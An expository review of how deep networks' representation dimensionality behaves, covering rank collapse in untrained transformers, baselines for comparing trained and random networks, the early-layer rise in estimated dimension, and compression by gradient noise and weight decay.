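Small losses of dimensionality add up over dozens of layers. In rank collapse, almost all the variation ends up in a few directions. Everett (2026), in *Transforming Rank*, studied this collapse in untrained transformers' feedforward blocks, which process each position in a text separately.

Her main measure was the effective rank of the Jacobian, a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. The effective rank counts the directions in which a small change to the input still noticeably changes the output. In a plain stack of layers, this count falls with depth because random weights shrink some directions and ReLU removes others.

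Residual connections, which add a block's input to its output as in a ResNet, slow this loss. Each block calculates

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \beta f(h_{\ell-1}),$$

where $f$ stands for the block's layers and $\beta$ for the weight given to their output. Even if $f$ loses many directions, the $h_{\ell-1}$ term carries them forward. Everett found that the rank depended on the size of the second term relative to the first, multiplied by the square root of the number of blocks. Quadrupling the depth therefore has about the same effect on the rank as doubling the weight $\beta$.

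Normalisation, which rescales activations to a standard size, affects this balance. The original transformer used Post-Norm, which normalises the sum after each block. Every block then contributes as much as the one before, and the rank collapses. Most current models use Pre-Norm, which normalises only the input to $f$. The sum grows as blocks add to it, so each new block changes it proportionally less, and the rank levels off. After 384 blocks, the blocks' accumulated contribution was 14 times the size of the original signal with Post-Norm and 2.4 times with Pre-Norm.

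Everett trained such networks on CIFAR-10 and found that accuracy dropped towards chance when the starting rank was only 1 to 2 per cent of the layer's width. A researcher who uses an untrained network with a collapsed rank as a baseline may therefore be comparing a trained network with one that could not have learned.

The representation can collapse in a different way. ReLU never outputs a negative number, so its average output is positive. If each block has a single weight matrix and ends in ReLU, every block adds to the same direction, whatever the input. Everett found that after 512 such blocks of 256 units each, one direction held essentially all of the total squared activation. With a second weight matrix after ReLU, as in real transformers, that direction's share was 70 per cent, and the effective rank stayed near half the layer's width.

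This second kind of collapse depends on the measure. The large direction is the average activation, which shifts the whole cloud away from the origin. This shift doesn't affect TwoNN, and most linear measures remove it by subtracting each unit's average. A network could have an effective rank near 1 before this subtraction and a high participation ratio after it. The collapse did not stop the networks from learning CIFAR-10. With Pre-Norm, the single-matrix networks came within one percentage point of the two-matrix ones at every depth up to 1,000, even though their representations started with a rank of about two.

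Attention causes a third kind of collapse, between the tokens of one text. An attention layer replaces each token's activations with a weighted average over all the tokens, then multiplies the result by a weight matrix. The averages differ less from each other than the original activations did, so the tokens become more alike. This makes the averaging weights in the next layer more equal, which speeds up the collapse.

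Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021) proved in *Attention is not all you need* that, in a network made only of attention layers with small enough weights, the upper limit on the differences between tokens is roughly cubed in every layer. If we ignore a constant, a difference of 0.1 becomes at most 0.001 after one layer and a billionth after two. They also showed that residual connections can prevent tokens from becoming alike, because one path carries the input past every attention layer unchanged. When they removed these connections from three language models (BERT, ALBERT and XLNet), the tokens quickly became alike both before and after training.

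Dong and colleagues concluded that normalisation plays no role. According to Everett, Wu and others revised this in 2024 by showing that attention with normalisation can settle at any rank.

Even if all the tokens in a text collapse to a single point, different texts can still have different points, so the dimension across texts need not be low. Studies of dimension usually take one point per text, whereas token collapse concerns the points within a text.

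### What a fair control needs

Poole and colleagues propose random networks as a "null model", a baseline for judging what is special about trained ones. As the results above show, two untrained copies of one architecture can have different dimensionality profiles just because one has larger weights. The untrained network therefore needs the same widths, residual connections and normalisation as the trained one, and its weights must come from the same distribution.

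The safest baseline is a checkpoint of the weights saved before the first training step. If no one saved one, new weights drawn from the same initialization distribution are a reasonable substitute. Dimension can change quickly at the start of training, so a checkpoint from after the first epoch is not a reasonable baseline.

To compare the untrained and trained networks, researchers must use the same images, estimator and settings, and should subtract the average activation from both networks or from neither. Random layers preserve short and long distances differently, which is another reason to try several numbers of neighbours.

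A single pair of networks is not enough, because the starting weights and the order of the training images are random. Error bars for the variation between classes do not include this randomness. It is better to train several networks from different random seeds and compare each one with itself before training.

Suppose a layer has estimated dimensions of 12, 15, 11, 14 and 13 in five untrained networks, and 15, 17, 15, 16 and 17 in the same networks after training. The changes are 3, 2, 4, 2 and 4, which average 3 with a standard error of about 0.4. Treating the two sets as unrelated gives the same average but a standard error of about 0.8, because it ignores where each network started.

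Even a well-matched random network may respond to changes differently from a trained one. Kalvakolanu (2026), in *Linear Algebra Foundations of Efficient Attention*, kept only the largest components of the attention weights in small transformers. In random networks, this raised the effective rank across tokens in the last layer from 17 to 40, averaged over ten seeds. In a trained GPT-2, it lowered the rank in the eighth layer from 4.2 to 3.6. The sizes of these effects are uncertain because the trained models processed only a small set of sentences, but the effects went in opposite directions, which is a reason to test any proposed mechanism in trained networks as well as random ones.

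## Why does the estimated dimension rise in the early layers?

The estimated dimension is nearly the same across the layers of an untrained VGG-16, but after training it rises steeply through the early layers. A layer cannot add true dimensions to its input, so the rise must come from the trained weights rearranging variation already in the images. Ansuini and colleagues suggest that the early layers remove strong variation unrelated to the labels, such as differences in brightness, which had hidden many weaker kinds of variation. Recanatesi and colleagues suggest instead that the early layers generate a large set of features, from which later layers select those that help distinguish the classes.

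### Digits with random brightness

Ansuini and colleagues found no early rise in a small network trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. These are white strokes on a black background, so their lighting varies little. To test whether lighting mattered, Ansuini and colleagues made a second version of the collection. For each image $x_i$ they drew one random number $\xi_i$ between 0 and 1, and added the same amount to every pixel:

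$$x_i^{\star} = x_i + \lambda\,\xi_i, \qquad \lambda = 100.$$

The added brightness, which is unrelated to the digit an image shows, reduced the estimated dimension of the input from about 13 to about 3.

A rough calculation shows why. Adding 100 to each of 784 pixels moves an image by $100 \times \sqrt{784}$, or 2,800 units. If the original pixel values run from 0 to 1, two digits are typically about 10 units apart. The 1,800 images in each sample therefore form a long thin line, with about 1.6 units of brightness between one image and the next. Each image's nearest neighbours come from the dozen or so others within 10 units of brightness. The estimate stays above 1 because the shapes of the digits still affect which of these are closest.

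The network trained on these images had two convolutional layers, each followed by pooling, and two fully connected layers. It classified about 98 per cent of the images correctly, so it had learned to ignore the brightness. The estimated dimension of its representations now rose in the first layers and fell in the later ones, as in the large networks trained on photographs.

A convolutional layer can remove the effect of brightness if the weights in each filter add up to zero. For example, a filter with weights of 1 and −1 on two neighbouring pixels gives a weighted sum of 0.7 for pixels of 0.9 and 0.2, and the sum is still 0.7 if both are 50 units brighter. With weights of 1 and −0.8, the extra brightness would add 10 to the sum, which is much larger than the difference between the pixels. Once the layer has removed the effect of brightness, the shapes of the digits determine which images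 are neighbours, and the estimate rises for the same reason as when a long strip becomes a square.

This is good evidence that removing irrelevant variation can produce the early rise, because Ansuini and colleagues created the rise by adding such variation. It is weaker evidence about photographs, whose brightness varies far less than that of the altered digits. The training also differed, with 200 epochs for the original digits and 5,000 epochs with other settings for the altered ones. Ansuini and colleagues compared only trained networks, so we don't know how the estimated dimension changes across the layers of an untrained network on the brightened digits. It would probably stay low, since random filters rarely have weights that add up to zero.

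The lack of a rise for plain digits may also depend on the network. When Konz and Mazurowski trained larger networks on enlarged digits, the estimate peaked almost halfway through the layers.

### Brightness, contrast and edges in photographs

Muratore, Tafazoli and colleagues (2022), in *Prune and distill*, tested whether a network trained on photographs loses information about brightness. They recorded the activations of 250 units from each convolutional layer of VGG-16 as it processed 1,500 ImageNet photographs. For each unit, they calculated how much information its activation contains about the brightness of the part of the photograph the unit covers. They did the same for contrast, the direction of the main edge and corners.

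In the trained network, information about brightness dropped sharply in the first layer and continued to decline in later layers. To remove brightness, a filter's weights must average close to zero. The average for each first-layer filter was close to zero, much closer than in the untrained network.

Contrast is harder to reconcile with the idea that early layers remove irrelevant variation. Ansuini and colleagues had named contrast and brightness as likely sources of such variation. But Muratore and colleagues found that information about contrast rose until the third convolutional layer, and only then fell below its level in the untrained network. Information about edges and corners peaked in the fifth layer.

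One experiment tested whether training caused the later loss by using networks with trained weights up to a certain layer and random weights after it. Information about contrast continued to grow through the random convolutional layers, so the trained weights they replaced discard it.

The estimated dimension of VGG networks peaks at a relative depth of 0.2 to 0.4, or roughly the third to sixth layer in VGG-16. By then the units have lost most of their information about brightness but are still gaining information about contrast and edges, so removing brightness is unlikely to account for the whole rise. The two explanations also overlap, because a filter whose weights sum to zero both removes brightness and responds to edges.

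Muratore and colleagues examined units one at a time, but many units together could still carry information about brightness even if each one carries little.

In another experiment by Ansuini and colleagues, the early layers raised the estimated dimension even for pictures very different from the photographs used to train them. They took a VGG-16 trained on ImageNet, retrained only its last layers to recognise 40 computer-generated objects, and measured the estimated dimension for 1,440 pictures of these objects. It rose in the first pooling layer and then fell steadily. The rise seems easier to explain by general operations, such as ignoring brightness or detecting edges, than by features specific to the ImageNet classes.

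### New neighbours

If the early layers remove brightness, they should also change which images are neighbours. *Hierarchical nucleation in deep neural networks* (2020) compares each image's neighbours in the layers of ResNet-152 with its neighbours in the raw pixels. The overlap disappears by about layer 34, where the estimated dimension also peaks. This is consistent with the early layers removing brightness, but the neighbours would also change if those layers were generating new features.

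The same study found that a few images with little detail became neighbours of a growing share of the others. Near the peak, these "hubs" lay at the centre of a cloud shaped roughly like a high-dimensional sphere.

Hubs could themselves raise the estimate. If an image's two nearest neighbours are both hubs near the centre of the cloud, they are nearly the same distance from the image, and TwoNN gives a high estimate when those two distances are nearly equal. Huang and colleagues similarly note that distance ratios close to 1 may inflate the estimate at the early peak.

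Ansuini and colleagues argue that hubs do not severely affect a well-defined estimate, because discarding images at random removes the hubs but leaves the estimate nearly the same. The estimate passed this check in the network retrained on computer-generated objects, but they published results only for the last pooling layer and later layers. The early layers, where the hubs appear, still need this check.

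### The visual cortex of rats

Muratore and colleagues also looked for the rise in brains, using existing recordings from anaesthetised rats. The rats had seen 10 objects in 38 views each, which differed in size, position and rotation, among other things. This gives 380 points for each brain area, with the average response of each neuron as a coordinate. The four areas form a pathway for recognising objects, starting with V1, the primary visual cortex:

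| Area, in order | Neurons recorded | TwoNN estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| V1 | 228 | Lowest |
| LM | 131 | Intermediate |
| LI | 260 | Highest |
| LL | 152 | Intermediate |

The area with the highest estimate also had the most neurons, but the order of the areas stayed the same when Muratore and colleagues used equal numbers of neurons and when they extrapolated to much larger numbers. The estimate fell much less from LI to LL than it does at the end of an image classifier. They suggest that this is because LL is not the last stage of the pathway.

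An earlier analysis of these recordings had shown that neurons carry less information about brightness and contrast further along the pathway. The rise therefore supports the removal explanation, but less strongly than Muratore and colleagues believe, because the neurons' responses also change in other ways along the pathway. For example, more neurons respond to corners, so the generation of features could explain the rise equally well. All the recorded animals had visual experience, so the recordings cannot show how much of the rise comes from learning.

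### More dimensions make classes easier to separate

The argument for feature generation rests on a result that Thomas Cover proved in 1965. There are $2^p$ ways to give each of $p$ points in $N$ dimensions one of two labels. Cover counted the labellings for which a flat boundary can separate the two groups of points. Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, derives this count by adding one point at a time.

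Take a labelling of the existing points that a flat boundary can separate. If some such boundary can pass through the new point, a tiny shift puts the point on either side, so there are two separable labellings where there was one. Otherwise the new point can have only one of the labels. Forcing the boundary through a given point uses up one dimension of freedom, so the number of labellings that double is $C(p, N-1)$, and

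$$C(p+1,N) = C(p,N) + C(p,N-1).$$

A single point has two separable labellings. Repeating the step from there gives

$$C(p,N) = 2\sum_{i=0}^{N-1}\binom{p-1}{i}.$$

For 10 points, which have 1,024 possible labellings, the results are:

| Dimensions | Separable labellings | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 92 | 9% |
| 5 | 512 | 50% |
| 7 | 932 | 91% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 100% |

The formula applies to boundaries that pass through the origin. It also assumes that the points are in general position, meaning that no $N$ of them lie in a flat space of fewer than $N$ dimensions through the origin. Real images can violate this assumption because they are so similar to one another.

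On this view, an early layer makes the later layers' work easier by spreading the images over more dimensions. Recanatesi and colleagues compare this to the support vector machine, an older type of classifier that can calculate many combinations of its inputs so that a flat boundary can separate the classes. They argue that training expands a representation only when this helps reduce the loss.

### Folding a line

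Cover's result concerns the linear dimension, so it does not apply directly to the intrinsic dimension. Consider points on a line at −1, 0 and 1, with the middle point in one class and the outer points in another. No single cut separates the classes. Suppose a layer has two units that compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. The three points move to (0, 1), (0, 0) and (1, 0). The two activations add up to 0 for the middle point and 1 for the outer points, so a straight line now separates the classes.

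The layer has folded the line into an L, which raises its linear dimension from 1 to 2 but leaves its intrinsic dimension at 1. If there were thousands of points along the line, TwoNN would still give about 1, because nearly every point's nearest neighbours would lie on the same arm of the L. *Logit-Based Losses Limit the Effectiveness of Feature Knowledge Distillation* (2025) describes a similar case, in which a change of axes followed by ReLU raises the linear dimension of three points from 1 to 2. A network can therefore gain the full benefit described by Cover's theorem without any rise in the nearest-neighbour estimate.

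A second mismatch is that Cover's theorem concerns the space containing all the classes, whereas both 2019 studies found the early rise within single classes. According to Cohen and colleagues' formula, a higher dimension within each class makes the classes harder to separate. Generating features might still raise each class's dimension as a side effect, but Cover's theorem gives no reason to expect this.

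Also, the theorem counts how many of the possible labellings can be separated, whereas a network has to learn only the true one, which is far from random.

### How much does ReLU contribute?

Recanatesi and colleagues found that ReLU increases the estimated dimension by a factor of 1.16 ± 0.19 across all their networks and classes. They describe this increase as consistent, but the range includes values below 1, and they did not publish the underlying data. Ten layers with a factor of 1.16 would multiply the estimate by 4.4, so something else must cancel much of the increase. Most of the compression comes from the weight matrices, although early convolutional layers tend to expand the representation.

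Feature generation may depend on ReLU, since without it several layers can do no more than a single weight matrix. But ReLU is the same function before and after training, so any difference between the trained and untrained networks must come from the weights. ReLU can also raise the estimated dimension in fully connected layers with random weights.

The effect may not be general either. *Geometric Analysis of Neural Regression Collapse via Intrinsic Dimension* (Andriopoulos, Dong and colleagues, 2025) studied networks that predict continuous quantities, such as the turning forces for a robot's joints, instead of classes. In these networks, ReLU slightly reduced the TwoNN estimate.

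### A hard task with no early rise

*How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (2023) introduced the Random Hierarchy Model, a classification task made from artificial rules. Each class can produce any of several groups of high-level features. Each feature can produce any of several groups of lower-level features, and so on down to the symbols the network receives. Groups that stand for the same feature are interchangeable, like synonyms.

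A network with one hidden layer needs a large fraction of all possible inputs to learn this task. Deep networks learn it from far fewer by learning which groups are interchangeable. They learn this for all levels at about the same number of training examples, but interchangeable groups at higher levels first produce nearly the same activations in deeper layers. The task therefore requires the kind of feature building that might be expected to raise the dimension.

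The estimated dimension of a trained convolutional network fell steadily with depth instead of rising in the early layers. The estimate was based on how quickly the average distance to the nearest neighbour shrinks as the sample grows. Doubling the number of points reduces this distance by about 29 per cent in two dimensions, but only 7 per cent in ten. The dimension falls because the network merges inputs, leaving fewer differences between them from layer to layer. The paper attributes the lack of an early rise to the absence of "spurious or noisy directions" in the data.

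This shows that a network can build features for a difficult task without an early rise. However, the symbols differ from photographs in ways that make this result more likely. All the symbols are equally far apart, so no single kind of variation dominates. The rules also appear to allow every possible sequence of symbols. If so, the input already varies as much as it can, which leaves little room for the estimate to rise.

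### Telling the explanations apart

The experiment with brightened digits distinguishes the two explanations most clearly. Adding brightness gave the network something to remove without changing the digits or their labels, and the estimated dimension then rose in the early layers.

Varying the number of classes provides a weaker test. If the early layers expand the representation to separate classes, more classes should require more expansion. Recanatesi and colleagues also trained their ResNet on CIFAR-100, which has similar photographs to CIFAR-10 but 100 classes instead of 10. They report no significant increase in the dimension of the layers, again without showing the data. We would expect this if the rise depended mainly on the images.

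The linear dimension is a problem for both explanations. In the brightened digits, more than 99.9 per cent of the variance lies along a single direction, so removing the brightness should greatly increase the number of components needed for 90 per cent of the variance. Generating features that a flat boundary can use should also increase the linear dimension. Yet the linear dimension had much the same profile in trained and untrained VGG-16 networks. The change that TwoNN detects in photographs may therefore involve directions with too little variance to affect the 90 per cent count. The entropy that Schulte and Rügamer measured can't distinguish between the two explanations, since it would rise under either.

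The missing experiment is the reverse of the one with the digits: taking irrelevant variation out of photographs before training. The usual preparation subtracts the same constants from every photograph, which leaves the differences in brightness between photographs intact. A researcher could instead give every photograph the same average brightness and contrast, then train a new network. A further network could learn labels that a flat boundary can already separate in the raw pixels, such as whether the left half of a photograph is brighter than the right. The explanations lead to different expectations:

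| Photographs and labels | If early layers mainly remove brightness and contrast | If early layers mainly generate features for the task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original photographs, usual labels | Early rise | Early rise |
| Equalised photographs, usual labels | Smaller rise | Similar rise |
| Original photographs, easy labels | Similar rise | Smaller rise |

Each network would need a measurement before training as well, because equalising the photographs changes the estimated dimension of the input.

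A less demanding test could use the partly trained networks of Muratore and colleagues, who measured information in them but not dimension. Information about brightness drops most in the first layer. If a trained first layer followed by random layers produced most of the rise in dimension, the loss of brightness information would be a likely cause. If the rise appeared only with trained weights up to about the fifth layer, detecting edges and corners would probably matter more.

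## Does noise in gradient descent compress the representation?

Training lowers the local dimension of the last layers in several image classifiers. Recanatesi and colleagues propose that the noise in stochastic gradient descent causes part of this compression by favouring representations that vary only in ways that affect the output.

### From noisy weights to a penalty

The argument concerns a network with one hidden layer. It turns an image into hidden activations $h$ and multiplies them by readout weights $w$ to get its outputs. The loss is the squared difference between the outputs and their targets $y$. A training step changes the weights by

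$$\Delta\Theta = -\eta\,\nabla L(\Theta) + z_t,$$

where $\Theta$ stands for all the weights, $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of the steps, and $\nabla L$ is the gradient for the whole training set. The noise $z_t$ is the difference that comes from using only one batch.

The parts of $z_t$ are correlated, which makes it hard to analyse. Recanatesi and colleagues replace it with independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ on each readout weight, drawn afresh for every image. With a single output, the loss for one image becomes

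$$\Big(y - \sum_j (w_j + \sigma\xi_j)\,h_j\Big)^2,$$

where each $\xi_j$ is a random number with mean 0 and variance 1. The expression in brackets is the ordinary error minus a noise term, $\sigma\sum\xi_j h_j$. Squaring it gives the square of each part and a product of the two. The product averages to zero, because the noise is as often positive as negative. The square of the noise term averages to $\sigma^2\sum h_j^2$, because the $\xi_j$ are independent. The average loss is therefore

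$$\Big(y - \sum_j w_j h_j\Big)^2 + \sigma^2\sum_j h_j^2 .$$

The noise adds a penalty on the summed squared activations. With $c$ outputs, each output has its own noisy weights and adds its own penalty, so the total is $c\,\sigma^2\sum h_j^2$. Recanatesi and colleagues omit the factor $c$. The argument works without it, but for ten classes the penalty is ten times as large as their formula implies.

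Some directions in activation space have no effect on the output. Variation along them adds to the penalty without reducing the error, so the loss is lowest when there is none. Along the directions that the readout uses, less variation lowers the penalty but can raise the error. Each of the $c$ outputs depends on the activations along one direction, so the readout uses at most $c$ directions. The linear dimension of the compressed layer is therefore at most $c$, which is 10 for ten classes.

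If the activations could take any values, the best ones would depend only on the target, and all the images of a class would end up at the same point. In a real network, the first-layer weights have to produce the activations from the pixels. Recanatesi and colleagues solved this case for a network without ReLU and found that the unused directions still vanish, but images of the same class can remain apart if there are more images than pixels.

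### A plane becomes a line

Take two hidden units and one output, with a readout weight of 1 for the first unit and 0 for the second. The average loss for one image is

$$(y-h_1)^2 + \sigma^2(h_1^2+h_2^2).$$

Setting the derivatives with respect to $h_1$ and $h_2$ to zero gives

$$h_1 = \frac{y}{1+\sigma^2}, \qquad h_2 = 0 .$$

If the images filled a patch of the plane before training and their targets vary continuously, the images now lie on a line, so both their linear and intrinsic dimensions have fallen from 2 to 1. The second unit's readout weight fluctuates around zero, so the unit has no effect on the output on average, but any activation in it adds random error.

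This compression can be very slow. If we assume for simplicity that gradient descent adjusts the activations directly, each step multiplies $h_2$ by $1-2\eta\sigma^2$. The table uses a learning rate of 0.01, the initial rate Recanatesi and colleagues used to train their image classifiers.

| Noise $\sigma$ | Optimal $h_1$ | Steps to halve $h_2$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.005 | 0.99998 $y$ | 1.4 million |
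| 0.05 | 0.998 $y$ | 14,000 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 $y$ | 140 |

Strong noise compresses quickly but makes the output 20 per cent too small. Weak noise leaves the output almost exact but compresses slowly. At a $\sigma$ of 0.005, $h_2$ would shrink by only 3 per cent in 60,000 steps (100 epochs with 60,000 images in batches of 100), or by 26 per cent if the penalty were ten times as large. By contrast, the distance of $h_1$ from its optimum halves about every 34 steps.

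Even then, $h_2$ approaches zero without reaching it, so the true intrinsic dimension stays at 2 after any finite number of steps. But the estimated dimension falls towards 1, as it does when a square is squeezed into a strip. Ten halvings shrink $h_2$ to about a thousandth of its original size.

### The penalty is on size

The penalty depends on how large the activations are, not on how many directions they occupy. For activations centred on the origin, a variance of 1 in each of ten directions gives the same penalty as a variance of 10 in a single direction. Dimension falls in this model only because the readout leaves some directions unused.

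Training can also reduce the penalty without removing any directions. If the readout weights double and the activations halve, the outputs stay the same and the penalty falls to a quarter. For one output and one hidden unit with readout weight $w$, the lowest possible average loss is

$$\frac{\sigma^2 y^2}{w^2+\sigma^2},$$

which approaches zero as $w$ grows. Recanatesi and colleagues avoid this problem by holding the readout weights fixed while they solve for the activations. In real training both change, and something else, such as a penalty on large weights, has to keep the readout weights from growing.

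Chen, Recanatesi and Shea-Brown (2023) later studied this difference between size and dimension in *A simple connection from loss flatness to compressed neural representations*. They started from the finding that noisy training often ends at flat minima, where small changes to the weights hardly affect the loss. The first layer multiplies the image by its weights, so a network that is insensitive to changes in those weights is also fairly insensitive to changes in the image. They proved that flatness limits how strongly the output can respond to a small change in the image, and how much the network can expand a small volume of images. Local dimension, which measures how evenly the compression is spread over directions, did not necessarily follow flatness. This makes sense, because shrinking every distance equally reduces the volume but not the dimension.

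ReLU also weakens the compression, because activations cannot be negative. Suppose two units have readout weights of 1 and −1, and the targets range evenly from −1 to 1. With very weak noise and no ReLU, the best activations are $(y/2, -y/2)$, which form a straight line. With ReLU, they are $(y,0)$ for positive targets and $(0,-y)$ for negative ones, which form an L. The activations then also vary in the direction where both units increase together, which the readout ignores, and the participation ratio is 1.47 instead of 1. Recanatesi and colleagues conclude that ReLU leaves the representation with a higher dimension, but in this example only the linear dimension is higher.

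### The noise that batches produce

Gaussian noise of constant size is a poor model of real gradient noise. With a squared error, the gradient of a readout weight is proportional to the error times the unit's activation. The noise is therefore larger for more active units, and it disappears if the network fits every training image exactly.

Farrell (2020), in *Revealing structure in trained neural networks through dimensionality-based methods*, calculated what this more realistic noise does over two steps with one image each. The gradient changes the hidden activations only along the readout direction. A random change to the readout in the first step can therefore affect the other directions only in the second step. On average, two steps multiply the activation of an unused unit $j$ by approximately

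$$1 - \eta^3 v^2 E\,(a_j^2 + \lVert w\rVert^2),$$

where $v$ is the variance of each input, $E$ is the average squared error, $a_j$ is the weight into the unit and $\lVert w\rVert$ is the length of the list of readout weights. The formula holds for a network without ReLU, in which each input feeds one hidden unit, the readout uses only one of these units and the readout weights have stopped changing on average.

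The effect depends on the cube of the learning rate. If the other quantities are all 1, halving an unused activation takes about 700,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.01, but about 700 at 0.1. The effect also depends on the error, so a network that learns quickly may compress less.

*Task-Driven Kernel Flows* (2026) proves that, in a layer read by $C$ linear outputs, the noise in the gradient of the activations spans at most $C$ directions, all of which the readout uses. With ten classes, a layer of 4,096 units has this noise in at most ten directions. The directions the readout doesn't use receive none of this noise directly, which fits Farrell's finding that their compression takes two steps.

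The structure of gradient noise can also make compression last longer. The rank of a weight matrix is the number of independent directions it can pass on. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) cites a 2023 result by Wang and Jacot that gradient noise cannot make the weights of a deep linear network (one without functions such as ReLU) jump from a lower rank to a higher one, although independent Gaussian noise sometimes can.

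Noise doesn't remove directions that the task needs. In *Learning the identity* (2026), two layers learn to reproduce their input. Equal noise in all directions favours orthogonal weight matrices, which keep all the input's dimensions. This agrees with the original argument, because the task needs every direction.

### Added noise and smaller batches

Recanatesi and colleagues tested their explanation in a seven-layer, fully connected ReLU network with 200 units per layer. They trained it on Fashion-MNIST using squared error, with and without Gaussian noise of size 0.005 on all weights between layers. The weights from the input started random, and each of the other layers started by passing on its activations unchanged.

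After training, the estimated dimension fell more across the layers in the network with added noise than in the one without. The noise was not negligible. Each unit adds as many as 200 noisy products, so its weighted sum fluctuated by about $0.005\times\sqrt{200}$, or 7 per cent, of the typical size of the activations it received.

The experiment supports the claim that noise can strengthen compression, but not that ordinary batches produce enough noise to do so. Varying the batch size is a more relevant test. Recanatesi and colleagues report that smaller batches led to stronger compression, but they show no data for this.

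In a later publication, Farrell compared networks trained on all the data at every step with networks trained on one example at a time. The networks had ten layers of weights, and the artificial data consisted of 60 clusters of points in two classes. With a squared error, the participation ratio of the last hidden layer fell to a low value only in the networks trained on one example at a time, whether or not they contained ReLU. With cross-entropy, a loss based on the probability that the network assigns to the correct class, ReLU networks gave the same result, but tanh networks compressed with both training methods.

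These networks used RMSprop, a variant of gradient descent that divides each weight's step by the typical size of its recent gradients. Farrell found no significant compression with ordinary stochastic gradient descent, which is a problem for the explanation because it was derived for that version. RMSprop takes larger steps for weights with small gradients, so it may amplify an effect that is otherwise too weak to notice.

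Another of Farrell's experiments tested the idea that training balances expansion against compression. He first trained VGG-11 only to increase the participation ratio of its layers, then trained it to classify images. The participation ratio dropped within the first epoch of classification training, and its final values were close to those of networks trained only to classify, as was the accuracy. The extra dimensions apparently didn't help classification, but the experiment doesn't show that noise removed them.

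Dropout, which randomly silences units during training, is another source of noise. In *From lazy to rich to exclusive task representations in neural networks*, Farrell, Recanatesi and Shea-Brown (2023) added it to a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. With more dropout, the representations of images in the same class lay closer together relative to the distance between classes, both with RMSprop and with stochastic gradient descent with momentum. This is evidence of compression in a realistic network, though the ratio of distances does not measure dimensionality.

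### Recurrent networks

A recurrent network applies the same weights to its own activations at each time step, so its steps resemble successive layers. *Gradient-based learning drives robust representations in recurrent neural networks* (Farrell, Recanatesi and colleagues, 2022) studied how learning changes dimension in such networks. In the experiments, which Farrell's thesis describes, each network had 200 tanh units. It received an input for one step and, after a delay of nine steps, had to assign it to one of two classes. The inputs again came from 60 clusters.

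Some networks started at the edge of chaos, where small differences neither grow nor shrink much. Others started with stronger random connections and were strongly chaotic. The table shows how the participation ratio changed over the time steps in the trained networks.

| Input | Started at the edge of chaos | Started strongly chaotic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 200 dimensions | Fell | Fell |
| 2 dimensions, sent to all units | Rose slightly | Rose until about step 7, then fell |
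| 2 dimensions, sent to two units | Stayed low | Rose, with no clear fall |

The 200-dimensional clusters were already separable by a flat boundary, so no expansion was needed, and both kinds of network learned to classify them perfectly. The two-dimensional clusters were not separable this way, and only the strongly chaotic networks classified them almost perfectly. When the input reached just two units, the networks that started at the edge of chaos had a median accuracy of about 75 per cent.

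Learning therefore raised or lowered the dimension depending on the task and the initial dynamics. The chaotic networks expanded two-dimensional inputs before training. Training added the later fall in dimension when all the units received the input, and strengthened the expansion when only two units did. These are changes in linear dimension, since the intrinsic dimension cannot exceed that of the input.

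Batch size had mixed effects here too. Without tanh, networks trained on squared error compressed the representation only when trained on one example at a time. With tanh, training on all the examples at once compressed it slightly under squared error and fully under cross-entropy. Farrell and colleagues report in their 2023 review that the compression in the recurrent networks disappeared when ordinary stochastic gradient descent replaced RMSprop. The networks still solved the task, mostly by changing the readout weights.

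The exception for tanh and cross-entropy points to a cause other than noise. Cross-entropy keeps falling as the correct output grows, so training pushes the activations to larger values. A tanh unit's output stays between −1 and 1, so different inputs from the same class can end up with nearly the same activations.

Kopp, Pernkopf and Geiger (2026), in *Compression Through Time*, give a similar explanation for LSTMs, a type of recurrent network. They restricted the hidden activations passed on at each step to −1 or 1 and measured their entropy, which here depends on how many different activation patterns occur and how evenly. In one experiment they left out the recurrent network and adjusted artificial activations directly to reduce the cross-entropy, and each class ended up with a single pattern. When they penalised the separation of points that had started close together, more patterns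 remained, and classification did not necessarily get worse. The loss can evidently make the members of a class alike without gradient noise, although low entropy is not the same as low dimension.

### Weight decay

Weight decay is a more direct way to remove unused variation. It adds $\lambda$ times the sum of the squared weights to the loss, so every step shrinks each weight. In the example with two hidden units, the output ignores the second unit, so the error doesn't change the weights into that unit. Weight decay multiplies them by $1-2\eta\lambda$ at each step. With a learning rate of 0.01 and a typical $\lambda$ of 0.0005, $h_2$ halves in about 69,000 steps, compared with 1.4 million for noise of size 0.005. Weight decay also keeps the readout weights from growing without limit.

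Galanti, Gupte and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing the Implicit Bias of Regularized SGD in Rank Minimization*, proved that weight decay and small batches together limit the rank of each weight matrix. In a fully connected layer, the gradient from one image has a rank of at most 1, so the gradient from a batch of $B$ images has a rank of at most $B$. Weight decay gradually erases the starting weights and the older updates. After enough training, the matrix is close to a sum of the most recent updates. Its relative distance from some matrix of rank $r$ is at most $\varepsilon$, where

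$$r = \frac{B\ln(2/\varepsilon)}{2\eta\lambda}.$$

This limit is often too high to be useful. For one of their networks, with layers of 10,000 units, they used batches of 6, a learning rate of 0.1 and a $\lambda$ of 0.008. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, the limit is about 11,200, which is more than the number of units.

Their experiments are more informative. In ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, smaller batches, higher learning rates and stronger weight decay all lowered the average rank of the weight matrices, and the reduction depended on weight decay. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) also reports that weight decay promotes low rank in practical networks, even when the initial weights are not small.

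Smaller batches therefore make the gradient noisier and also lower the rank of each update. Either effect could explain the stronger compression that Recanatesi and colleagues reported with smaller batches. A better test would add noise to full-batch training without weight decay and compare it with small-batch training with weight decay.

A low-rank matrix also doesn't necessarily reduce the intrinsic dimension. A cloud of points with an intrinsic dimension of 20 can usually pass through a matrix of rank 100 without losing dimensions. Weight decay cannot be the only cause of compression, because Farrell and colleagues found compression in recurrent networks trained on cross-entropy with no added penalty.

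Added noise can even make a representation less compressed. In *Implicit Bias of SGD in Multivariate ReLU Networks* (2026), networks with 1,000 hidden units learned very small datasets, starting from tiny weights and using weight decay. With almost no added noise, the learned functions were made of flat pieces joined at sharp edges, which a few distinct units can produce. With more noise, the functions became smoother, which takes a greater variety of units. The added noise was independent and Gaussian, so the experiment doesn't show that noise from batches would have the same effect.

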